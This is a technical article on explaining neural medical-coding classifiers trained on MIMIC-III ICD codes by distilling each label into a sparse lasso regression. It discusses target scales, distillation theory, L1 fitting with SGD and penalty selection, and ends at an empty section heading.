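# Explaining a multi-label neural classifier with one sparse linear model per label

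## Networks that assign many labels, and explaining them after training

A multi-label classifier reads a document and decides, for every label on a fixed list, whether that label applies. Any number of labels can apply at once, so one hospital record may need the codes for pneumonia, diabetes and a broken hip. Neural networks do this well, but they have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a network chose a label. One approach is to train a second, simpler model to reproduce the network's outputs, and then inspect the simpler model. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried this on a network that assigns diagnosis codes, using one linear regression per code. Their *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2022) extended the experiment to three networks.

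In *Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks* (Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2020), the network first turns the text into a vector of numbers, h. For each label l, it then computes a score, z = w·h + b, using weights w that belong to that label alone. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. The program assigns each label whose probability exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. A classifier that must pick exactly one label uses the softmax function instead, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, so one label's probability can rise only if others fall. Separate sigmoids don't impose this constraint, so ten labels can all have a probability of 0.9, or every label can have a probability near zero.

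### The coding task and three networks

The labels in the main example are codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. American hospitals need these codes for billing. The documents are discharge summaries, each covering one patient's stay. They come from MIMIC-III, an anonymised collection of intensive-care records available to researchers under a data-use agreement. Human coders tagged each stay with codes for diagnoses and procedures, using 8,922 different codes in all.

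Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, set up the version of the task that later work copied. They used 47,724 summaries for training, 1,632 for validation and 3,372 for testing. (Wood-Doughty and colleagues (2022) give 47,724 as the size of the whole dataset, apparently by mistake.) The average training summary has 1,485 words and 15.9 codes. Most codes are rare. In *TransICD*, Biswas, Pham and Zhang (2021) found that 87.5% of them appear on fewer than 100 summaries each.

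Mullenbach and colleagues built the first of the three networks, DR-CAML. It slides a filter along the text to compute a vector for each short stretch of words. Then, for each code separately, it gives every position in the document a weight and averages the vectors using those weights, a method called attention. The average goes into that code's sigmoid. "DR" stands for description regularisation, an extra term in training that pulls the parameters of a rare code towards those of codes with similar official descriptions. The attention weights also serve as a built-in explanation, since they mark the passages that counted most for a code, though researchers dispute how far such weights reflect a network's actual reasoning.

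The second network, HAN, is older. Yang, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016). It uses attention to combine words into sentence vectors, and again to combine sentence vectors into a document vector. They used it for tasks with a single right answer, such as predicting the star rating of a restaurant review, and gave it a softmax output. Dong and colleagues used a multi-label version for ICD coding and noted that HAN cannot highlight different passages for different codes, because it has one set of attention weights for the whole prediction.

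TransICD, Biswas and colleagues' network, combines a two-layer transformer with a separate set of attention weights for each code. It covers only the 50 most frequent codes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues found that retraining it on the full list took too much computation, so their results for TransICD are for a much easier problem than their results for the other two networks.

These systems date from 2016 to 2021, and medical coding methods have since improved. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained several generations of coding models on the same cleaned MIMIC-III data. They measured micro-F1, which balances missed codes against wrongly added ones, pooled across all documents and codes. A perfect score is 100. CAML, the plain version of DR-CAML, scored 50.9, and PLM-ICD, a 2022 classifier built on a language model pre-trained on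 biomedical text, scored 59.7. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, scored at most 5.7 when only prompted to write out the codes and 56.6 after training for the task. On the 50 most common codes, the trained Qwen3-4B beat PLM-ICD, 73.6 to 68.1.

Large language models now have their clearest advantage on rare codes. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 150 summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor dataset, with 1 as a perfect score. PLM-ICD led on common codes with 0.656 but scored 0.227 on rare ones, where a fixed sequence of steps run by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, scored 0.560. So classifiers with one sigmoid per label are still competitive, and one could fit linear copies to PLM-ICD. A system that writes its codes as text is harder to copy this way, because it outputs a list of codes without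 a ready-made probability for each code it left out.

### Copying a network into a simpler model

The copies in question read a document as a bag of words: a list recording how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in it, with the order of the words thrown away. A linear model multiplies each count by a coefficient and adds up the products:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … 

Here x₁ is the count of the first vocabulary word, w₁ is its coefficient, and b is a constant. If "pneumonia" had a coefficient of 0.8 and occurred twice, it would add 1.6 to the prediction, regardless of its position in the document or the words next to it.

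Training a simple model to predict a complex network's probabilities is usually called knowledge distillation. The network is called the teacher, the simple model the student, and the probabilities soft targets. The student receives the same documents as the teacher.

Researchers were training readable models to imitate neural networks before the technique was called distillation. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed Trepan, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. It collected the network's answers to a set of inputs and grew a tree of yes-or-no questions that matched those answers as closely as possible. In the next decade, the aim shifted to making models smaller and faster. "Model compression", a 2006 paper by Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil, showed that a small network could imitate a large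 collection of models with far less storage and computation.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its current name and tested the value of soft targets, which are the probabilities a trained model produces. A speech-recognition network trained on all the available data reached 58.9% accuracy on test data. Trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels, the same network reached 44.5%, and only because training was stopped before accuracy fell. With the full model's probabilities as targets, it reached 57.0% on the same 3%. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.001 may both become "no" as ordinary labels, but a student trained on the probabilities themselves can also learn how close each document came to getting the label.

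Later work returned to student models that people can read. Wood-Doughty and colleagues list predecessors that used decision trees, short sets of if-then rules and linear models, on problems from criminal justice and lending to image classification. Some of this work has a different purpose from theirs. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022), as its title indicates, uses the teacher to improve a readable model. It also describes the classic method, which trains the student on a mix of soft targets and true labels.

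Wood-Doughty and colleagues train the student without the true labels, which is the right choice for an explanation. True labels would pull the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong, and a hospital that wants to understand its coding software will be especially interested in those mistakes.

### One copy for everything, or a new one for each document

A student fitted to all documents at once gives a global explanation, which describes how the teacher behaves over its whole range of inputs. The best-known alternative, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), gives local explanations, one prediction at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It also fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs, but it fits a new one for each document.

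To explain one prediction, LIME makes thousands of copies of the document, deleting words at random from each. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. LIME then fits the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies z, where f is the classifier and π(z) is the weight. A cap on the number of words in g keeps the explanation short enough to read.

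Ribeiro and colleagues used such a list to explain a classifier that was 94% accurate at separating newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They found that it relied on the word "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Each list holds only for one document and its near neighbours. Ribeiro and colleagues say that a word can matter a great deal locally and little overall, or the reverse, and combining thousands of local lists into one general account is difficult. In their 2021 preprint, Wood-Doughty and colleagues also object that the damaged copies are texts no doctor would write. Other researchers have exploited this weakness by building discriminatory models that appear unbiased on LIME's artificial inputs, so LIME's explanations hide the discrimination. A global student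 needs no artificial inputs and can also make predictions for new documents, so anyone who finds it accurate enough could use it in place of the teacher.

The global student has a harder task than LIME, though, because it must use the same coefficient for "line" under a given code in every summary. LIME may give the word a large weight in one summary and none in the next. If the teacher treats a word very differently from one context to another, a local fit may still match the teacher where the global fit fails.

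### What makes an explanation good

People easily mistake a convincing explanation for an accurate one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the program never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

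Asking experts whether an explanation looks sensible cannot test its faithfulness, and neither can measuring whether it helps people do their work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, and their results would improve, even though the highlights would not explain the system's reasoning.

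When the explanation is itself a predictive model, as a student is, we can conveniently measure how closely its outputs match the teacher's, which the literature calls fidelity. Wood-Doughty and colleagues use fidelity as their test of faithfulness. This is a looser standard than the definition above, because it compares the models' outputs without examining how each model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. For biomedicine, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* that explanation methods must be faithful, while plausibility is important but not essential. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and objects to after-the-fact explanation of opaque models in general.

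Whether the student is easy to understand is a separate question, which Wood-Doughty and colleagues assess using three criteria from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same criteria.

- **Simulatability:** a person could take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
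- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp on its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** the training method has known properties, such as a proof that it will arrive at a unique solution.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues hold that a linear model on a bag of words meets all three criteria. It does best on decomposability, because every input is the count of an ordinary word. The claim needs more care for simulatability, since Lipton warns that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Each student has about 50,000 coefficients, roughly one for each word in the vocabulary. Across 8,922 codes, that makes some 446 million coefficients, about seventy times the 6.14 million parameters of CAML. Nobody can take in the whole set. A person can follow one code at a time, but only if most of its coefficients are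 zero. To push them to zero, training uses an L1 penalty on the size of the coefficients.

### The procedure from start to finish

1. Train the teacher on documents with their true labels, or take a network that someone has already trained. Access to its parameters is unnecessary; its outputs are enough.
2. Run the teacher on the training documents and store its probability for every label on every document. Take the logarithm of each probability.
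3. Turn each document into a bag of words.
4. For each label separately, fit a linear regression that predicts the stored logarithms from the word counts. The fit minimises the squared error plus the L1 penalty, whose strength is a number called α. Each regression takes minutes on an ordinary processor.
5. Run teacher and students on documents that neither saw in training, and measure how closely their outputs agree.
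6. Read the coefficients. For a label as a whole, they show which words raise or lower the prediction. For a single document, find the run of four consecutive words with the highest average coefficient and show it with five words of context on either side.

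## Turning the network's probabilities into training targets

The students' training data is a table with one row per document, one column per label and the teacher's probability in each cell. For MIMIC-III, with 47,724 training summaries and 8,922 codes, the table holds about 426 million numbers, or 1.7 gigabytes at four bytes each. A table of the true labels would have the same shape, but fewer than one cell in 500 would hold a 1 and the rest would hold a 0.

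Wood-Doughty and colleagues take the logarithm of every probability and fit one regression per label. They do not use the true codes to fit them, because each regression has to predict the network's output, even when that output is wrong. Ba and Caruana (2013) note in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that a perfect copy would make exactly the same mistakes as the original.

### Which documents to run through the network

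Unlabelled documents work as well as labelled ones. In one experiment, Ba and Caruana added a million unlabelled images from a larger collection to their 50,000 labelled ones, ran all of them through a group of trained networks, and fitted a shallower network to the outputs. A hospital could do the same with old discharge summaries that nobody has coded.

The student could also copy a commercial product whose parameters are secret, since, as Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out, a dataset containing the product's predictions is enough. Some closed systems give slightly different answers each time, which adds noise to the targets. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, averaging k answers per document reduces the resulting variance in the student's coefficients in proportion to 1/k. The result depends on whether the averaging happens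 before or after taking logarithms. If two runs give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, their average is about 0.05, but averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.01.

The student should learn from documents the teacher did not train on. A teacher can partly memorise its training documents, and its probabilities for them are then closer to 0 or 1 than its probabilities for similar new text. Suppose a rare code appears on three training summaries, all of which the teacher has memorised. It might output 0.99 for the code on each of them and 0.05 on a new summary with much the same wording. A student fitted to those three would give the words far more weight than they have in the teacher's predictions on new records. If the teacher is also overconfident on new text, the student should copy that overconfidence, because it is part of the teacher's real behaviour.

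Ba and Caruana ran into this problem in speech recognition, where they had to reuse the training set because they had no unlabelled recordings. They report that this widened the gap between student and teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved that more data may not help by constructing a problem in which the error of a student trained this way never falls below a fixed level. Their remedy, cross-fitting, divides the data into parts and labels each part with a teacher trained only on the others. They tested it on a credit dataset, using large collections of decision trees as both teacher and student. Cross-fitting raised the student's AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by up to 4 percentage points.

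Cross-fitting is useful for training an accurate student, but it is poorly suited to explanation because it trains several new teachers, none of which is the network the hospital uses. Summaries written after that network was trained are a better choice.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues do not say that they kept the students' documents separate from the networks' training documents. They ran the networks over MIMIC-III, and about 90% of the summaries in this version of the task are training documents, so the students probably learned mostly from text used to train the networks. They measured agreement on separate test documents, so their published scores already include any resulting loss of agreement.

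### Three scales for the target

The squared error depends on the scale of the target. The student can predict the probability p that the label applies, its logarithm ln p, or its log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). The table gives the squared error for three wrong predictions on each scale.

| Target | 0.5 predicted, teacher 0.9 | 0.0001 predicted, teacher 0.001 | 0.99 predicted, teacher 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
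| Raw probability, p | 0.16 | 0.0000008 | 0.00008 |
| Log-probability, ln p | 0.35 | 5.30 | 0.00008 |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 4.83 | 5.31 | 5.34 |

On the raw scale, error depends only on the absolute gap between two probabilities, so mistakes among tiny probabilities add almost nothing to the loss. On the log scale, it depends on their ratio. Being wrong by a factor of ten gives a squared error of 5.30 whether the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01 or a thousand times smaller, while predicting 0.5 instead of 0.9 gives a small error because the two differ by less than a factor of two. Log-odds are symmetric for probabilities near 0 and near 1, so confusing 99% with 99.9% gives about the same error as confusing 0.1% with 0.01%.

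This matters most for rare labels, and most codes in MIMIC-III are rare. Suppose the network gives a code a probability of 0.9 on 50 training summaries and 0.001 on the other 47,674. A student predicts 0.5 for the 50 and 0.0011 for the rest, which is 10% too high. On the raw scale, the 50 summaries contribute 8 to the total squared error and the rest contribute 0.0005. On the log scale, the 50 contribute 17 and the rest 433, so the fit would prioritize trivial errors on the low-probability summaries over large errors on the other 50. With log-odds, the contributions are 241 and 434, which are much more balanced.

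So when a code is rare, the coefficients of a student trained on the log scale mainly show which words move the network's prediction from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely". Readers usually want to know which words make the network assign the code, and those may be different. A student trained on the raw scale has the opposite weakness, because it learns nearly everything about the code from 50 documents.

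Ba and Caruana argue for keeping the information in small probabilities. In their example, a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. Training a student model directly on these numbers will mostly fit the third and lose the difference between the other two, which the network also learned. They instead trained their students on logits, the scores a network computes just before converting them into probabilities. This gave better results than using squared error on the probabilities or KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. However, their goal was accuracy, and their students were neural networks trained on tasks with one right answer per input, so their result is only indirect evidence about which scale makes a linear model the most faithful copy.

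The word "logit" also causes some confusion. Ba and Caruana's networks end in a softmax, where the logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus an amount that is the same for every class. Log-probabilities and logits are then nearly interchangeable, and *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), a follow-up, describes logits as unnormalised log-probabilities. Dao and colleagues write the loss with ln p and credit it to Ba and Caruana. With a separate sigmoid for each label, the two are different:

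ln(p/(1 − p)) = z  but  ln p = −ln(1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the network's score for the label before the sigmoid. The log-odds recover this score exactly from the output probability alone. When p is small, the log-probability is almost the same as the log-odds. At p = 0.001, both are about −6.91. As p approaches 1, the log-probability approaches zero while z keeps rising. At p = 0.999, the log-probability is −0.001 and the log-odds are 6.91.

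If the teacher were a logistic regression on word counts, its log-odds z would be a weighted sum of those counts. A linear student could then match the log-odds perfectly, but no linear student could match the log-probabilities.

A linear prediction also has no upper limit. If a log-scale student predicts 0.3, its estimate of the probability is e^0.3, or about 1.35. This doesn't matter when the student is only used to rank documents or apply a threshold, but anyone who needs a probability has to cap the estimate at 1. A raw-scale student can predict values above 1 or below 0, while the sigmoid keeps a log-odds student's estimates between 0 and 1.

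Both logarithmic scales are undefined at zero. If a commercial system rounds its probabilities to two decimals, it will report 0.00 for most codes on most summaries. The analyst then has to replace the zeros with some small number, and on the log scale that arbitrary choice can largely determine the fit.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues give no reason for choosing log-probabilities and report no comparison with other scales. The log scale is convenient because each occurrence of a word multiplies the predicted probability by a fixed factor. For a network with sigmoid outputs, however, log-odds still look like the better default. They are almost equal to log-probabilities when the probabilities are small, and they preserve the differences among confident predictions.

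### What the teacher adds to a regression on the labels

One could skip the teacher and fit a linear model to the true labels. On the raw scale, the difference between that model and the student has an exact formula. Let x be the word counts, y the true label (1 or 0) and f the teacher's probability. Fit both models by least squares, with the same inputs and no penalty. Given unlimited data, their coefficients are:

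label-trained: Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y)
student: Σ⁻¹Cov(x, f)

Cov(x, y) lists how strongly each word's count varies together with the label. Σ contains the covariances of the word counts with one another, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for words that tend to occur together. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

difference = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y − f)

The term y − f is the teacher's error. If the errors are uncorrelated with every word count, the difference is zero, so the student has the same coefficients as a model trained directly on the true labels. The teacher can be badly wrong about individual patients, as long as its errors don't tend to be higher or lower in documents that contain a particular word.

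The formula can be checked with a single input that records whether a summary contains the word "stent". Suppose 20% of summaries with the word have a certain code, and 2% of the others do. The label-trained coefficient is then 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. If the network's average probability is 0.15 for summaries with the word and 0.02 for those without it, the student's coefficient is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. The coefficients differ by 0.05 because the network underestimates the code's frequency by that amount when "stent" is present.

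If the classifier being explained is a logistic regression fitted without a penalty, its errors on the training data are exactly uncorrelated with every input. A linear regression trained on its raw probabilities for the same documents therefore has exactly the same coefficients as one trained on the labels. A neural network's errors may be correlated with word counts, so any difference between the two sets of coefficients is information about the network.

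*Distill-and-Compare* (2017) turns this comparison into an auditing method. It fits one readable model to the scores of a closed system, such as a lender's risk ratings, and another to what actually happened, such as whether borrowers defaulted. Differences between the two models suggest where the scores differ from actual outcomes. Both models must be of the same type and use the same data and inputs, because otherwise the differences could come from the fitting. The conclusion is also more reliable the more closely the first model matches the scores and the more accurately the second predicts outcomes.

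The formula does not apply directly to Wood-Doughty and colleagues' experiment. They use logarithms, and 0 has no logarithm, so a regression on their scale cannot be trained on the labels. Their baseline is instead a logistic regression, which differs from the students in its targets, its scale and its measure of error. Some of their students predicted the true codes better than this baseline, but the soft targets are only one possible cause. They also have about 50,000 words and only 47,724 training summaries. With more words than documents, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, and without a penalty infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the training data equally well.

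### Less noise in the targets

Even when the formula gives a difference of zero, a student trained on a limited number of documents can do better with the teacher's probabilities than with the true labels, because the labels are noisy. Suppose 100 summaries have similar wording and each has a 2% chance of having a certain code. On average, two of them will have it, but there is a 13% chance that none will, and a regression on the labels would then give the wording a negative weight for that code. If the teacher outputs 0.02 for each summary, the student trains on the correct probability for all 100.

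Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. Training minimises the average error over a sample, which is an estimate of the average error over all possible documents. Using the true probability of each label as the target leaves the expected value of that estimate unchanged. It also lowers the estimate's variance, unless the labels contain no randomness or the model's error is the same whichever label turns up. They tested the idea with logistic regression on artificial data with ten inputs, where the true probabilities were known. Models trained on the probabilities were clearly more accurate than models trained on labels when examples were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the sample grew towards 500.

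Real teachers only estimate the true probabilities, and for this case Menon and colleagues derive a two-part limit on the error. The first part comes from random variation in the sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of the student's training examples. The second depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and adding training examples does not reduce it.

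A more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. Menon and colleagues distorted the true probabilities in artificial data without moving any across 0.5. This left the teacher's accuracy unchanged, but linear students trained on the distorted probabilities became less accurate. They also trained teachers of increasing depth on images from 100 classes. Deeper teachers classified more images correctly, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

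Lower noise in the targets helps an explanation by making the coefficients more stable. The teacher's systematic errors are a defect only when the goal is correct diagnoses; an explanation of the teacher should reproduce them. It should therefore omit the correction proposed by Dao and colleagues, which uses the true labels to adjust the targets where the teacher is wrong. On the log scale, the full correction also divides by the teacher's probability, so it becomes very large when that probability is near zero.

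In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) prove that when the teacher and student are both linear classifiers with sigmoid outputs, the student recovers the teacher's coefficients exactly once it has at least as many training examples as inputs. The teacher's score can be calculated from its exact probability, so each document gives one equation in the unknown coefficients, and 1,000 independent equations are enough to find 1,000 unknowns. A yes-or-no label shows only which side of the threshold the score is on.

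With fewer examples than inputs, Phuong and Lampert's student recovers only the part of the teacher's coefficients that the training documents determine. The MIMIC-III students have slightly fewer training documents than inputs, so they could not fully recover even a linear teacher without further assumptions, such as that most coefficients are zero. The larger obstacle is that the real teachers are not linear. No single set of word-count coefficients can match their outputs on every document, and collecting more documents will not change this.

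Later theory has mostly refined this account. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) studies stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients using a few examples at a time, so they keep fluctuating around the best solution. With a well-chosen weight on the teacher's outputs, distillation reduces this fluctuation, and better teachers reduce it more. Wood-Doughty and colleagues fit their students with this kind of algorithm, though without mixing in true labels. In *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, Li and He (2026) again find that bias and variance are separate sources of error in a linear example, and add a third from limits on the model's rank. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still presents Menon and colleagues' explanation as one of the main ones.

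Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) come closest to copying a closed system in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*. They train a student only on a teacher's predictions for new, unlabelled inputs. The student sometimes predicts the true outcomes better than its teacher and sometimes much worse. They also study weighted combinations of teacher and student, and find that with fixed penalties, adding unlabelled data can make even the best combination less accurate.

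Dang and colleagues also prove that unlabelled data is not enough to determine the right weights. The true values could be the teacher's predictions plus random noise or the student's predictions plus random noise, and the unlabelled inputs and the teacher's outputs would be the same either way. A hospital that wanted to replace its network with the student would therefore need some summaries with true codes to find out which is more accurate.

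## How the L1 penalty selects words for each label

An ordinary least-squares fit would leave nearly all of a label's 50,000 coefficients non-zero. One could limit the number of words directly, but finding the best 20 words out of 50,000 means searching through far too many combinations. The L1 penalty gives an approximate answer that is much easier to compute. For one label, the fit chooses the constant b and the coefficients w₁ to wₚ that minimise

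½ · mean[(t − b − w₁x₁ − … − wₚxₚ)²] + α · (|w₁| + … + |wₚ|)

Here t is the teacher's log-probability for the label, the x's are word counts, and the mean runs over the training documents. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. The factor of ½ follows *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the guide to the fitting method in scikit-learn, the software library that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used. Some programs leave out the ½, which halves the effect of a given α, so values of α from different programs are not directly comparable.

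The penalty is easiest to understand when the words are uncorrelated and every count is on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. The objective then splits into one piece per word, plus a constant:

½w² − zw + α|w|

In this expression z is the mean of x(t − t̄) over the documents, where t̄ is the average target. Without a penalty, the best coefficient is z itself. With the penalty, a positive coefficient has to make the slope w − z + α equal to zero, so w = z − α, which is only positive if z is greater than α. By the same argument, a negative coefficient has to equal z + α, and z must be below −α. If z lies between −α and α, moving w away from zero in either direction raises the cost, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. A single formula, called soft thresholding, covers all of these cases:

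w = sign(z) · max(|z| − α, 0)

With α = 0.1, a word with z = 0.45 gets a coefficient of 0.35, a word with z = 0.12 gets 0.02, and a word with z = −0.08 gets 0.

An L2 penalty charges for the squares of the coefficients. Its pull weakens as a coefficient gets smaller, so it shrinks all of them and sets none to zero. The elastic net mixes the two penalties. If a is the L1 share of the mixture, the elastic net applies soft thresholding at αa and divides the result by 1 + α(1 − a), a formula given in *Descriptor Selection via Log-Sum Regularization for the Biological Activities of Chemical Structure*. Here are the three words again, with α = 0.1 throughout:

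| Penalty | z = 0.45 | z = 0.12 | z = −0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| L1 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.41 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Elastic net, a = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

Words in real documents are correlated, so the fit has to find all the coefficients together. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives the conditions that any solution must meet. Each word's covariance with the residual (the target minus the prediction) must be exactly α or −α if the word's coefficient is non-zero, and anywhere from −α to α if it is zero. A word therefore enters the model only if it helps to explain something the other words leave unexplained.

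### How the fitting program reaches exact zeros

Stochastic gradient descent goes through the documents one at a time. It compares each prediction with its target and moves the coefficients of the words in that document slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It also shrinks each coefficient slightly toward zero to account for the penalty.

In its simplest form, this procedure almost never produces a zero. If a coefficient is 0.003 and the penalty step is 0.005, the coefficient becomes −0.002, and the next penalty step pushes it back to 0.003. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Training for L1-regularized Log-linear Models with Cumulative Penalty* (Tsuruoka, Tsujii and Ananiadou, 2009) discusses an obvious fix, which is to set the coefficient to zero whenever the penalty would change its sign. This still leaves many small nonzero coefficients. If a word occurs in one of the last documents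 processed, that document pushes the word's coefficient away from zero, and training ends before the penalty can bring it back.

Their solution tracks both the total penalty that any coefficient could have received so far and the penalty that each coefficient has actually received. Suppose the first total is 0.5, and a rare word's coefficient has received only 0.1 because it has been zero for most of the training. If a document then pushes that coefficient up to 0.3, the program applies the outstanding penalty of 0.4, and the coefficient returns to zero.

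Tsuruoka and colleagues compared these versions and a batch method that uses all the training data for every step on dividing sentences into phrases.

| Training method | Non-zero weights | F-score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 455,651 | 93.64 |
| Stopping at zero | 87,792 | 93.65 |
| Running totals | 28,189 | 93.68 |
| Batch method | 18,109 | 93.62 |

The largest model has 25 times as many non-zero weights as the smallest, with practically the same accuracy. The models tested were more complicated than the students, but the same could happen with the students, so a high agreement score between student and teacher is no evidence that the student's list of words is short.

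Wood-Doughty and colleagues used scikit-learn's SGDRegressor. According to its documentation page, *sklearn.linear_model.SGDRegressor*, it sets a coefficient to 0.0 whenever the penalty would push it past zero. The L1 algorithm comes from Tsuruoka and colleagues, according to the library's guide. In their test, their method of keeping running totals still left 56% more non-zero weights than the batch method. Some of a student's smallest coefficients may likewise be left over from the fitting. SGDRegressor shuffles the documents at random, so an easy check is to fit the same label again in a different order and see which words drop out.

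### Why the scale of the word counts matters

The penalty applies to the coefficient, whose size depends on the units of the input. If the counts are on their original scale and the words are uncorrelated, the solution for one word becomes

w = sign(c) · max(|c| − α, 0) / v

where c is the covariance between the word's count and the target, and v is the variance of the count. The word survives only if |c| is greater than α. Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, a word whose count varies little needs a stronger correlation to get in. A word that occurs once in half of the summaries has a standard deviation of 0.5. For a word that occurs once in 50 of the 47,724 training summaries, the figure is about 0.03, so its correlation with the target has to be 15 times as strong.

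Dividing each count by its standard deviation removes this disadvantage, but one occurrence of the rare word then counts as 31 units, so a few documents can determine its coefficient.

Scale also affects the fitting, because each step for a word is proportional to its count in the document. In the library's documentation, the example for SGDRegressor includes the advice to always scale the input, but the guide has an exception for word frequencies, which have a natural scale. Wood-Doughty and colleagues do not report whether they scaled the counts, so it is unclear how strict their values of α were.

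### One α for thousands of labels

For every label there is a value of α above which all the coefficients are zero. When no word is in the model, the best prediction is the average target t̄, and the residual is t − t̄. By Tibshirani's conditions, the model stays empty as long as no word has a covariance larger than α with that residual. The limit is therefore

α_max = the largest value, over all words, of |mean of xⱼ(t − t̄)|

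with each xⱼ centred on its mean. This limit varies a great deal between labels. Take the rare code from the comparison of target scales, with a probability of 0.9 on 50 summaries and 0.001 on the rest. The two log-probabilities differ by 6.8. With unscaled counts, a word's covariance with this target is 0.0071 for each extra time it occurs, on average, in the 50 summaries compared with the rest. If α is 0.01, a word needs at least 1.4 extra occurrences per summary to get in. A word that occurs exactly once in each of the 50 summaries and nowhere else would identify the code perfectly, and its coefficient would still be zero.

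Suppose a common code has a probability of 0.8 on 40% of the summaries and 0.05 on the others. A word's covariance with the target is then 0.67 per extra occurrence, so at the same α the word needs only 0.015 extra occurrences per summary, about a ninetieth of the number needed for the rare code. A great many words could meet this condition. Many would drop out because they overlap with stronger words, but the explanation could still be very long, while the one for the rare code is empty.

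Lowering α for every label doesn't solve the problem. At α = 0.0001, the requirement for the rare code falls to 0.014 extra occurrences, which many words will meet by chance. If a word occurs once in half of all summaries, its average count in 50 randomly chosen summaries will typically differ from its overall average by about 0.07.

A better approach is to set α separately for each label, as a fraction of that label's α_max. *Penalized negative binomial models for modeling an overdispersed count outcome* describes how the widely used program glmnet does this, starting at α_max and working down through 100 values evenly spaced on a log scale. One could then choose the value for each label by checking how closely the student matches the teacher on validation documents.

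Wood-Doughty and colleagues instead chose one setting per teacher. They searched over L1, L2 and elastic net penalties with α from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, and chose L1 for all three teachers. They used α = 0.0001, the library's default, for DR-CAML and 0.01 for TransICD. They also used 0.01 for HAN, without a separate search, because HAN's training had not used the published validation set.

The value for HAN is more worrying because that student covers the full list of codes, most of which are rare. However, empty models cannot have been the norm. A model with no words gives every document the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. The HAN student's AUC against the true labels averaged 0.870 over codes, so at most about a quarter of the codes in that average could have had empty models.

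Even with a careful search, the α that gives the best predictions usually lets in too many variables for a good explanation. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, showed this with data on vitamin production in 115 samples of bacteria, using the activity of 4,088 genes as inputs. They kept 6 genes that were correlated with production and shuffled the values of each of the others across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could only be noise. They then chose the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The chosen model included 14 of the shuffled genes.

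### Are the students simpler than the network?

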